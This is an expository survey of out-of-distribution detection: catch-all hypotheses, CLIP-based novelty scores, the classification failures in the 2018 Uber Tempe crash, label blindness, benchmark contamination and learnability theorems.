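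Each method therefore needs a source for q. A model with an extra class learns q from the photographs that engineers label "other". Navarro and Kemp's model of human judgement sets q by treating all feature values as almost equally likely under "new". Both choices can be sensible, but each assumes something about what new things are like.

Adding a new hypothesis also requires a rule for reassigning probabilities. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman discussed the option of taking the new hypothesis's probability from the catch-all. Suppose the probabilities are 57% cat, 38% dog and 5% other. If someone proposes "fox" and gives it 3%, the catch-all shrinks to 2%, while cat and dog keep their ratio of three to two. Foxes have a known appearance, so later evidence can raise or lower the probability of "fox" in the ordinary way. Earman objected that the catch-all shrinks each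 time, so later hypotheses have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later turned such ideas into a formal system, open-minded Bayesianism. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that their system loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that a learner's predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper also offers a modified system that keeps a version of this guarantee.

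Another option is to leave the catch-all's probability unspecified and treat every other probability as conditional on the list of classes being complete. This is a reasonable way to read an ordinary classifier, but it leaves out the probability that the list is complete, which a detector needs.

"None of these" has no meaning without a list of categories, but the list doesn't determine when a detector should choose it. For that, the detector needs some standard for how likely the input would be if it fit none of the listed categories. That standard doesn't have to consist of categories, so the catch-all supports the strong claim less than it seems to.

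### Comparing a picture with thousands of words

Vision-language models let engineers describe "other" with words instead of example pictures. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. One network turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes each picture's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. Engineers can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

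In 2022 Yifei Ming and colleagues used CLIP as a detector by applying softmax to a picture's similarities with the known class names. But those probabilities still add up to 100% over the known classes. Xue Jiang and colleagues (2024) added about 10,000 other words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, choosing words whose meanings are far from the class names. In simplified form, their score is

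S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) + Σ_other exp(s_j / τ)].

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the picture and class name k, s_j is its similarity to one of the other words, and τ is a temperature of 0.01. A low score means the picture is probably novel.

Suppose a picture of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.20 with "dog" and 0.18 with "cat". With only these two names, softmax gives "dog" 88%. If the list of other words includes "aircraft", with a similarity of 0.27, the score falls to 0.1%, and the detector flags the picture. A related word can also work. If the best match is "wing", at 0.25, the score is still only 0.8%.

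On a common set of tests, with ImageNet as the familiar data, Ming and colleagues' method has an average AUROC of about 0.91 and Jiang and colleagues' about 0.94. Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang (2024) raised the average to about 0.97 by also comparing each picture with the features of earlier test pictures that the detector had flagged. The unfamiliar pictures in these tests show wild species, scenes and textures. Such detectors do much worse when the new classes are very similar to the known ones.

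In the aeroplane example, the detector finds a category that fits the picture better than "cat" or "dog", rather than finding that the picture fits no category. CLIP's training data almost certainly included many captioned pictures of aeroplanes, so the aeroplane is new only relative to the engineers' list of two classes. On this view, vision-language detectors behave as the strong claim would predict, with far more prior categories than an ordinary classifier has.

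But the score can also fall when no word fits. Suppose a picture shows an object that nobody has named. Its similarity is again 0.20 with "dog" and 0.18 with "cat", and only 0.15 with each of the 10,000 other words. None of those words matches better than "dog", but together they lower the score to 1.7%. A real dog might have a similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat", giving a score of 98% against the same words. The many weak matches add up to a fixed total that a known class has to outweigh. The detector flags the unnamed object because it isn't similar enough to any known class, without matching it to another category.

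Researchers could test the two explanations by removing "aircraft" and every related word from the list, then checking whether the detector still flags aeroplanes. If it does, it doesn't depend on finding the right name. This wouldn't remove categories from CLIP's features, which come from millions of captions full of nouns. Zhang and Zhang's method relies less on names because it compares pictures with other pictures, although it starts from the list of words.

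Most photographs also contain more than one thing. A photograph of a dog on a leash may match "leash" quite well, which lowers its score even though the dog is familiar. Engineers also have to leave out words such as "puppy", or real dogs would match them. Removing words close to the known classes makes it harder to detect new classes that resemble the known ones.

### How an Uber test vehicle classified a pedestrian

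On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

The software could classify a detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and the typical goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane.

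This design had two serious weaknesses. The software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. It also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. The table shows what happened in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
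|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the Volvo's path |

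The radar detected the woman first, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, made the later detections. Together they detected her throughout the last five seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The delay used up the distance that the Volvo needed to stop. The software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. A rough calculation from these limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres at 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted a path for the woman as a "bicycle". The Volvo was then about 46 metres from her. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 20 metres away and needed about 40 to stop.

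Even then the software didn't brake at once. Uber had added a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

Classification errors were only part of the cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

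The class "other" did work as a kind of detector. At 5.2 seconds the lidar had registered an object and the software had marked it as unknown. But the software then predicted that the object would not move. The label "other" doesn't support that prediction, because an unknown object may be a fallen branch or something walking into the road. Likewise, the catch-all hypothesis doesn't support predicting a particular symptom.

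After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes. Uber then ran its own test of the new version on the sensor data from the crash, and reported that the software classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't show how much keeping earlier positions contributed.

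### Registering an obstacle without naming it

Many object detectors still label unknown objects as a known class. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a detector that draws a box around a giraffe and labels it a horse with 96% confidence. Their method then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the features inside the box to the average of each known class, and ranks the result against familiar objects in boxes of similar size. The giraffe ranks in the lowest 1%, while a real horse ranks at 92%.

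The method uses features from the last layer before the parts of the network built only for the known classes. Lee and colleagues argue that training doesn't encourage later layers to keep the features that distinguish a giraffe from a horse. With street scenes as the familiar data, the method had AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.975 on two sets of unfamiliar objects.

This is a good result, but the method still measures distance from known classes. It also scores only objects that the detector has drawn a box around, so a sofa in the road gets no score if the detector misses it.

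Robots can also find obstacles without classifying them. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the occupancy grid in 1985 for a robot with sonar. The method divides space into cells and estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid. An echo from a cell raises its odds of being occupied, and a beam that passes through lowers them. The calculation is the same for a car, a sofa or an object that nobody has named. If a cell starts at even odds and each echo multiplies the odds by 4, three echoes bring them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

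Neural networks can learn to detect occupied space without class labels. Ben Agro and colleagues (2024) trained one on lidar scans to predict which parts of space are occupied now and which will be a few seconds later. The scans themselves provide the correct answers, since later laser beams show where solid objects were.

When a model must also name what occupies a space, it can again struggle with objects that fit no listed class. Occ3D, a set of driving tests that Xiaoyu Tian and colleagues published in 2023, requires a model to name the contents of each occupied cell and includes a class for objects outside the usual list. Their own model's predictions overlapped with the true cells by about 42% for cars but only about 8% for this extra class. The low figure may partly come from cells that the model marked as occupied but misnamed, which a vehicle could still brake for.

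Detectors that start from classes also have trouble finding strange objects in lidar scans. In *Spotting the Unexpected* (2025), Alexey Nekrasov and colleagues published scans of roads with unusual objects on them and adapted several existing models to find the objects. The models did poorly, even though the objects had reflected the laser beams and so appeared in the data.

Obstacle detection without classes can also fail. A cloud of exhaust or a plastic bag can reflect enough light to look solid, and Uber introduced its one-second pause because of such false alarms. A hole in the road may not produce the echo that an obstacle would. Predicting motion is also harder without classes, since a child standing at the kerb is more likely to move into the road than a litter bin is. But a system can predict a good deal from an object's earlier positions alone. An object that has moved 1.4 metres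 towards the vehicle's lane in the last second will probably move about as far in the next one, whatever it is.

An occupancy grid shows that something is there, which is often enough for a vehicle to brake. But it responds to an ordinary car in the same way as to an unknown object, so as a detector of new classes it would have an AUROC of about 0.5. It is therefore not by itself a counterexample to the strong claim.

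A vehicle can also compare the grid with a map. Uber's vehicles drove only on routes that the company had already scanned, and the maps included fixed objects such as buildings. A system that subtracts such a map from the current grid can flag anything that wasn't there before, without classifying objects. This is a counterexample to the strong claim, but only for new objects in known places. It also fits the weak claim, because the map is the standard of comparison. The system still couldn't tell a new kind of object from a car that had parked there since the company made the map.

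## Unseen facial expressions and how test sets decide what counts as novel

A vehicle can flag a new obstacle by comparing the road with a map, but some new classes, such as unseen facial expressions, are much harder to detect without using categories. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) trained a network on photographs of faces without expression labels, then tested whether detectors using its features could flag expressions left out of training. The detectors did barely better than guessing. When the researchers mapped which parts of a photograph affected the features, they found no strong response around the mouth or eyebrows.

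The network was trained with SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different photographs different ones. Hair, face shape and lighting are probably enough to match the copies, so learning to detect whether a person is smiling would help little.

### The label blindness theorem

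Hong Yang and his co-authors prove that under certain assumptions such a network must fail, a problem they call label blindness. They divide an image x into two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. For a face, x₁ might be the person's identity and x₂ their expression. The network turns x into a representation z and uses it for a training task y₁ that depends only on x₁. Training minimises

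L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁),

where I is mutual information and β is a positive constant. The argument about domain feature collapse uses the same kind of loss.

The theorem assumes that z is sufficient, meaning it keeps everything in the image that helps with the training task. It also assumes maximal compression, so z has the lowest loss of all sufficient representations.

All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the task, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them. If the image fully determines z, the first term is the amount of information in z. Training therefore favours the sufficient representation that contains the least information.

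Suppose the photographs show 32 people with four expressions each, all equally common, and the task is to tell the people apart. Identity takes 5 bits of information and expression takes 2. Expression gives no information about identity, so, as with the domain features, keeping those 2 bits raises the loss without helping with the task. The best representation therefore contains no information about expression, so I(x₂; z) = 0.

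Leaving one expression out of training doesn't make it detectable. If identity and expression are independent, removing every surprised face leaves the same mix of people, so the task and the best representation stay the same. A surprised face then produces the same representation z as a neutral face of the same person, and no score computed from z can have an AUROC above 0.5. This unrepresented difference follows from the training task.

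Real images rarely divide into fully independent parts. To cover cases where the features contain a little information about the label, Hong Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a label y from features z:

H(e) + P(e) log(n − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y).

Here n is the number of labels, P(e) is the chance of a wrong guess, H(e) is the entropy of whether the guess is wrong, and H(y) is the entropy of the label. With seven equally common expressions, features that carry no information about expression give an error rate of at least 86%, the same as guessing. If they carry half a bit, the error rate is at least 51%. But the inequality bounds the error in naming the expression, and a detector only has to rank new expressions above old ones, so the bound is at best a rough guide to AUROC.

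### How much real networks compress

The theorem applies only if real networks discard information their training task doesn't need. Hong Yang and his co-authors support this assumption with a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who reported that networks first fit their training data and then gradually lose information about the input.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed that account in 2018. They found that the later loss of information depended on the type of unit in the network, and that networks of ReLUs, which many image classifiers use, generally didn't show it. But networks did compress the parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task, even when the total information about the input kept rising. This makes partial label blindness plausible, but it doesn't show that networks discard everything irrelevant, and SimCLR's loss doesn't directly penalise them for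 keeping irrelevant information.

The theorem also applies to networks that learn from labels. A classifier trained to label faces with people's names would be equally insensitive to expression, and the classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks was trained with labels but still failed to flag the dogs. Labels help when the features needed to tell the known classes apart also distinguish the new class. A classifier that separates anger from happiness has to use the mouth and eyebrows, so a surprised face may give it an unusual combination of features.

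### Withholding classes from a single dataset

To test for label blindness, Hong Yang and colleagues propose the Adjacent OOD benchmark. They withhold a random quarter of a dataset's classes, train on the rest, and measure how well a detector separates the withheld classes from the others. They repeat this with three random choices of withheld classes. All the images come from the same collection, so a detector can't separate them by source.

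They used seven facial expressions, 196 cars identified by make, model and year, and 101 kinds of food, and also ran some methods on CIFAR. They tested SimCLR, a network that had learned to recognise how far an image was rotated, and a diffusion model. The diffusion model filled in parts of each image hidden in a checkerboard pattern and scored the image by how much the result differed from the original. CLIPN, a relative of CLIP, is a zero-shot detector, meaning it works from class names without training on the dataset. The table gives the AUROC.

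| Method | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, maximum softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |
| Diffusion | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | – | – |
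| CLIPN, maximum softmax | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 | – | – |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 | – | – |

On faces, the methods that learned without labels detected unseen expressions about as well as guessing. The results varied by several percentage points between runs, partly because the held-out quarter of the seven expressions was only one or two. But the features weren't useless for detection in general, since the nearest-neighbour score with SimCLR features learned from the same faces separated faces from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997.

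The CIFAR results are evidence against complete label blindness. SimCLR reached 0.776 on CIFAR-10, so its features must have kept some information that distinguishes the withheld classes. Hong Yang and his co-authors suggest that these classes look less alike and that SimCLR learns their relevant features better.

Labels helped, but the labelled classifier's FPR@95 on faces was still 88%, compared with 95% for guessing. Comparing this classifier with the other networks is not quite fair, because it used a different score. The researchers resized all images to 64 × 64 pixels, which may have hurt every method on cars.

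CLIPN's results seem to depend on the captions it learned from. Many captions give a car's make and model, but those containing "angry" often accompany pictures without a face, such as one of an angry fist. CLIPN did well on cars and food, where it had probably seen many of the withheld classes by name during its earlier training. The researchers had withheld those classes only from the list of known names.

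Open-set researchers have long split single datasets in this way, as Zhang and colleagues point out, although Hong Yang and his co-authors present this kind of test as new to OOD detection. Their work is new mainly in using classes that look very alike and in testing methods that learn without labels.

Hong Yang and colleagues also prove that any finite random sample can miss a class. For example, a disease that accounts for one case in 1,000 has about a 14% chance of being absent from 2,000 random records. Real collections are usually worse than random samples, since medical records compiled today can't include a disease that first appears next year.

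### How OpenOOD chooses its new images

For ImageNet classifiers, OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 ImageNet photographs as familiar images and five other datasets as new ones. The near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs.

Zhang and colleagues designed the OpenOOD benchmark to prevent some common errors. Earlier researchers had sometimes tuned their detectors' settings on the same images they tested them on, which made the results look too good. OpenOOD sets aside images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. In the benchmark's first version, some classes in the outlier training data also appeared in the test data, so a detector could learn to recognise the supposedly unfamiliar classes during training.

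None of the roughly 40 methods did best on every benchmark. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.906, while ASH, which removes many of a network's weaker feature values, had 0.753. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, ASH did better, with 0.782 against 0.711 for nearest-neighbour distance. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

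### Known objects in supposedly novel images

Many images in the standard test sets aren't novel. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used for ImageNet, and counted an image as novel only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background.

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
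| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a known object is in the image by chance, such as oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat.

These errors can penalise better classifiers. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the photograph, which the test counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 misidentified a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image and the test counted this as a success. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector apparently missed contained a known object.

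Contamination also complicates the earlier example from Li and colleagues, who found that logit-based scores couldn't separate the "striped" class in Textures from ImageNet photographs. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the striped images often show zebra stripes, and zebra is an ImageNet class. The classifier may therefore have been right about some of the images it seemed to get wrong.

To build NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", Bitterwolf and his co-authors inspected every image themselves and kept 64 classes. Their best detector missed most images of several classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the same seals correctly, so the photographs contained distinguishing information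 that the detector failed to use.

### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, but differences in style can make them look better. If the new photographs come from another website, a detector may respond to the lighting or framing instead of the new object.

To reduce this effect, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took new classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. They removed classes that include or belong to known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream", and classes that people confuse in photographs, such as violas and violins. The remaining 637 classes, with 31,807 images, include no living things because the labels for organisms overlap in too many ways, so the dataset can't test whether detectors flag new animals.

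The table gives the average AUROC across 13 networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat the baseline, maximum softmax probability, by 5.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the newer scores beat the baseline by more than one point. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from detecting differences in style, although the two test sets also contain different classes, which could also explain some of the gap.

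William Yang and colleagues also compared photographs of new objects with sketches of known ones. A detector of new classes should rate the photographs as stranger than the sketches, but every score did this less than half the time. The maximum softmax probability did so in 46% of comparisons and nearest neighbours in only 26%. Zooming in on an ostrich in one photograph barely changed the classifier's confidence but made the photograph sharply stranger by some of the newer scores.

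The researchers then tried detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Nothing is familiar to a network that has seen no training data, so a detector should do no better than guessing. The detectors did no better than guessing on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred photographs as stranger than clear ones and noisy photographs as more familiar. This isn't a counterexample to the weak claim, because the scores apparently responded to some simple property, such as smoothness, that doesn't reliably indicate novelty.

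### Benchmark scores in 2026

Recent results vary widely with the test set and the network. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026) reprints results for the maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50. *Fi-ImageNet-1K* (September 2026) lists the best results from a comparison of newer detectors. In October, Lee and Kang published results for GEN, a score that refines entropy, on a different network. The table gives the AUROC.

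| Test set | Maximum softmax, ResNet-50 | GEN | Best in *Fi-ImageNet-1K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.927 |
| NINCO | 0.800 | 0.888 | – |
| iNaturalist | 0.884 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| Textures | 0.824 | 0.891 | – |
| OpenImage-O | 0.849 | 0.947 | – |
| ImageNet-OOD | – | – | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | – | – | 0.842 |

The best AUROC on SSB-hard, 0.927, is suspiciously high because 41.6% of the test images show known objects. A detector that rejected all the other images and treated these like ordinary ImageNet photographs would score 0.584 + 0.416 / 2, or about 0.79. The best detector must therefore have rejected many images that show known objects.

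One possible reason is that some networks have already learned finer categories. SSB-hard's classes come from ImageNet-21K, which many researchers use for pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a rainbow lorikeet as familiar because ImageNet has a class for lorikeets, but a network that learned rainbow lorikeets as a separate class might treat them as new. However, they found no substantial difference when they tested whether this pretraining helped more with the classes it covered than with others. The images may also differ from ImageNet photographs in other ways.

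*Fi-ImageNet-1K* introduces a test of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set, so the new and familiar images come from the same source. The best AUROC on this test was 0.842. The best FPR@95 was 65%, meaning that a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 65% of new ones. Recent detectors can therefore do very well on plants from iNaturalist and still accept most new images that come from the same source as the familiar ones.

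### When two testers want different answers

What counts as novel depends on which differences the tester cares about. Suppose two teams each train a detector on the same unlabelled photographs of 30 people, none of whom looks surprised. If one team studies emotions, it wants its detector to flag surprised faces and accept strangers. If the other uses its detector to control a door lock, it wants the reverse.

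Given a known person who looks surprised and a stranger who looks happy, the first team wants the detector to score the surprised face higher, and the second wants it to score the stranger higher. A detector that ranks 70% of such pairs correctly for the first team ranks only 30% correctly for the second. No detector can beat guessing for both teams on these pairs, however much information its features keep.

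The detector therefore needs something besides the photographs to determine which difference matters. This could be labels for expressions or a score that uses only the area around the mouth and eyebrows. The example supports the weak claim that a detector needs a suitable standard of comparison. It supports the strong claim less, because labelled categories are only one way to provide that standard.

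The same problem can arise even when the training data has labels. William Yang and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles that is given a picture of a cat. The cat is new if the classes are "dog" and "vehicle", but familiar if the classifier has learned to separate animals from vehicles. The training pictures fit both pairs of classes. The researchers avoided such cases in ImageNet-OOD by using WordNet to identify the broadest categories that ImageNet's classes might represent.

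Some researchers want detectors to flag any image that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is new. This goal can change which score looks best. With ImageNet-OOD as the new data, the maximum logit was slightly better than the maximum softmax probability at finding new classes (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798) but worse at finding errors (0.841 against 0.869). Its advantage on new classes came mainly from accepting more photographs of familiar objects that the classifier had mislabelled, not from rejecting more new objects.

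A system may also need to respond differently to different kinds of novelty. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) introduces a test built from automatic-camera photographs of wildlife in the Serengeti. The test includes several kinds of novelty, and a system has to identify which kind it has found and choose a suitable response. For example, a new species might need a new label, while a change in lighting might only require adjusting the classifier.

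Missing some new classes can be acceptable. Hong Yang and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect whether any disease is present. If it mistakes a new disease for a known one, it has still detected a disease. The same mistake could be dangerous if the system also chose the treatment.

### Objects that people can't name

Tests made from labelled classes contain only things that people can already categorise. Every withheld expression has a name, and so does every class in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues left an image out of NINCO when they weren't sure whether it showed a known class. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also tends to remove images that are hard to categorise. They chose NINCO's classes by hand and acknowledge that nobody can sample randomly from all the concepts a model might encounter.

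These tests can measure how well a detector flags new classes that its features represent, and they can reveal differences that its features leave out. But they can't measure how it handles an input that fits neither a learned category nor a human one.

Artificial images come somewhat closer, although they usually have names too. Bitterwolf and his co-authors made 17 sets of simple images, including plain colours and noise, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images in it. ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks, although all three had done well on NINCO with a suitable network. With one network trained only on ImageNet, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. A broken camera might produce a black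 image in practice.

Psychologists who study how children learn words have collected better examples. In 2016 Jessica Horst and Michael Hout published photographs of unusual objects that most adults can't readily name. Researchers could mix such photographs with photographs of familiar objects taken against the same background, then compare the results with those for new objects that have names. People might still call an unusual object "a plastic thing", so the test would work best for objects that lack a specific name.

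Detectors might do worse on objects that nobody has had a reason to name than on named ones. People tend to name differences that matter to them, and networks trained on labels or captions learn features that reflect those names. An unnamed object might differ from familiar things in ways that these features don't capture. But it might also be so oddly shaped that almost any detector would flag it.

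## Theorems on when detection can be learned from familiar data alone

Zhang and colleagues proved that any guarantee about detection needs an assumption about the novel data. Learning theorists have tried to work out which assumptions are enough for a guarantee when the training data contain no novel inputs. Fang and colleagues set out the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They extended the theory in 2024.

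### What counts as learning to detect

In this theory, a learner is an algorithm that takes familiar samples and produces a rule for accepting or flagging inputs. Engineers don't know exactly which data the rule will face, but they may know which pairs of familiar and novel distributions are possible. Fang and colleagues call each pair a domain, and a set of possible pairs a domain space. For example, one domain space contains every pair in which the two distributions never produce the same input.

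Detection is learnable in a domain space if some algorithm gets close to the best available rule for every pair in it, given enough familiar samples. The error rate of a rule h on a pair D is

R_D(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the rule gets wrong, R_out is the share of novel inputs that it accepts, and α is the share of all inputs that are novel. If A(S) is the rule that algorithm A produces from a set S of n familiar samples, learnability requires

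E[R_D(A(S))] − min R_D(h) ≤ ε(n) for every pair D.

Here E is the average over samples, the minimum is over the rules the learner may choose from, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every pair, so a single bad pair breaks the guarantee. It also has to work for every value of α, which the learner doesn't know.

### When familiar and novel data overlap

Suppose some dogs and some foxes produce the same blurred silhouette, which makes up 10% of the familiar photographs and 30% of the novel ones. If one input in ten is novel, accepting the silhouette causes errors on 3% of all inputs and flagging it causes errors on 9%, so accepting it is better. If half of the inputs are novel, accepting it causes errors on 15% and flagging it on 5%, so flagging it is better. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which rule is better,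 however many photographs it receives.

Fang and colleagues prove that a single pair of overlapping familiar and novel distributions makes detection unlearnable if the learner can choose a rule that makes no errors on familiar data and another that makes none on novel data. With one familiar class, a rule that accepts everything and a rule that flags everything meet this condition. Unlearnable here means that no algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the best rule, not that detectors do badly whenever data overlap.

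AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap can still keep a detector from reaching the best possible AUROC. Suppose the familiar source produces inputs A and B equally often. If the novel source always produces A, the best ranking puts A above B in strangeness. Its AUROC is 0.75, because a novel A ranks above every familiar B and ties with every familiar A. If the novel source always produces B, the same ranking has an AUROC of 0.25. Ranking A and B as equally strange gives 0.5 in both cases, below the 0.75 possible in each.

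### Why separate data can still defeat a learner

Removing the overlap doesn't always help, partly because the available rules may be too simple. Suppose the familiar inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, equally common, and the learner can only choose rules that accept a single interval. Half of all inputs are novel. If every novel input is 4, accepting everything from 1 to 3 makes no errors. If every novel input is 2, that rule accepts all of them and has an error rate of 50%, while accepting only 1 would reduce it to 25%. The familiar data are again the same in both cases, and either rule can have an error rate 25 percentage points higher than the best available rule.

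Theorists measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Intervals on a line, which accept the points inside them, have a VC dimension of 2. They can accept or flag any two points in any combination, but no interval can accept 1 and 3 while flagging 2. In ordinary learning, where the algorithm receives labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension is enough for the algorithm to learn. Fang and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for detection, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if for every input some rule flags it and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept.

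Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, fully connected networks and detectors that use softmax or energy scores can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network could then memorise the familiar inputs and flag everything else. With ten possible inputs and 1,000 samples, this rule would wrongly flag less than 0.4% of familiar inputs on average. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, so memorising the familiar ones does not help in practice.

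Other assumptions are more useful. If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one rule is nearly the best available on both the familiar data and every novel distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues also show that the nearest-neighbour score becomes reliable with enough data if the inputs have a limited range and a gap separates familiar from novel ones. They describe detection without such a gap, when new classes resemble old ones, as an open question. They conclude that engineers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

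### A gap too small to notice

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the learner choose any rule, so a failure to learn can't result from a restricted choice of rules. They distinguish two standards of learning. In uniform learning, engineers can calculate in advance a number of samples that will be enough for every pair of familiar and novel distributions. In non-uniform learning, the number of samples the algorithm draws before stopping may depend on the data. Non-uniform learning is easier to achieve, but it's still impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and novel data don't overlap.

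To see why, suppose the familiar data are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. In some of the possible pairs, the familiar data have a tiny gap, and the novel source always produces one number y inside that gap. If the gap is 0.00001 wide and the algorithm draws 1,000 samples, there is a 99% chance that none would fall there even without the gap, so the algorithm can't tell whether the gap exists. With more samples, a smaller gap would still go undetected.

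A rule that accepts most numbers will accept many possible values of y, while one that flags most numbers will raise false alarms when there is no gap. Let λ be the highest expected error rate that an algorithm has on any pair. It must accept any given y with a probability of at most λ/α, or its errors on novel inputs alone would exceed λ. On average, it then accepts at most a share λ/α of the numbers between 0 and 1. When there is no gap, its error rate is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This can't exceed λ either, so

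λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If half of all inputs are novel, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 25%.

The same example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The conjecture, as Garov and Chaudhuri state it, is that detection is learnable if the rules have a finite VC dimension and, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions, include one rule that is nearly the best on both. Rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one have a VC dimension of 1, but the learner can't tell from familiar data which number to leave out.

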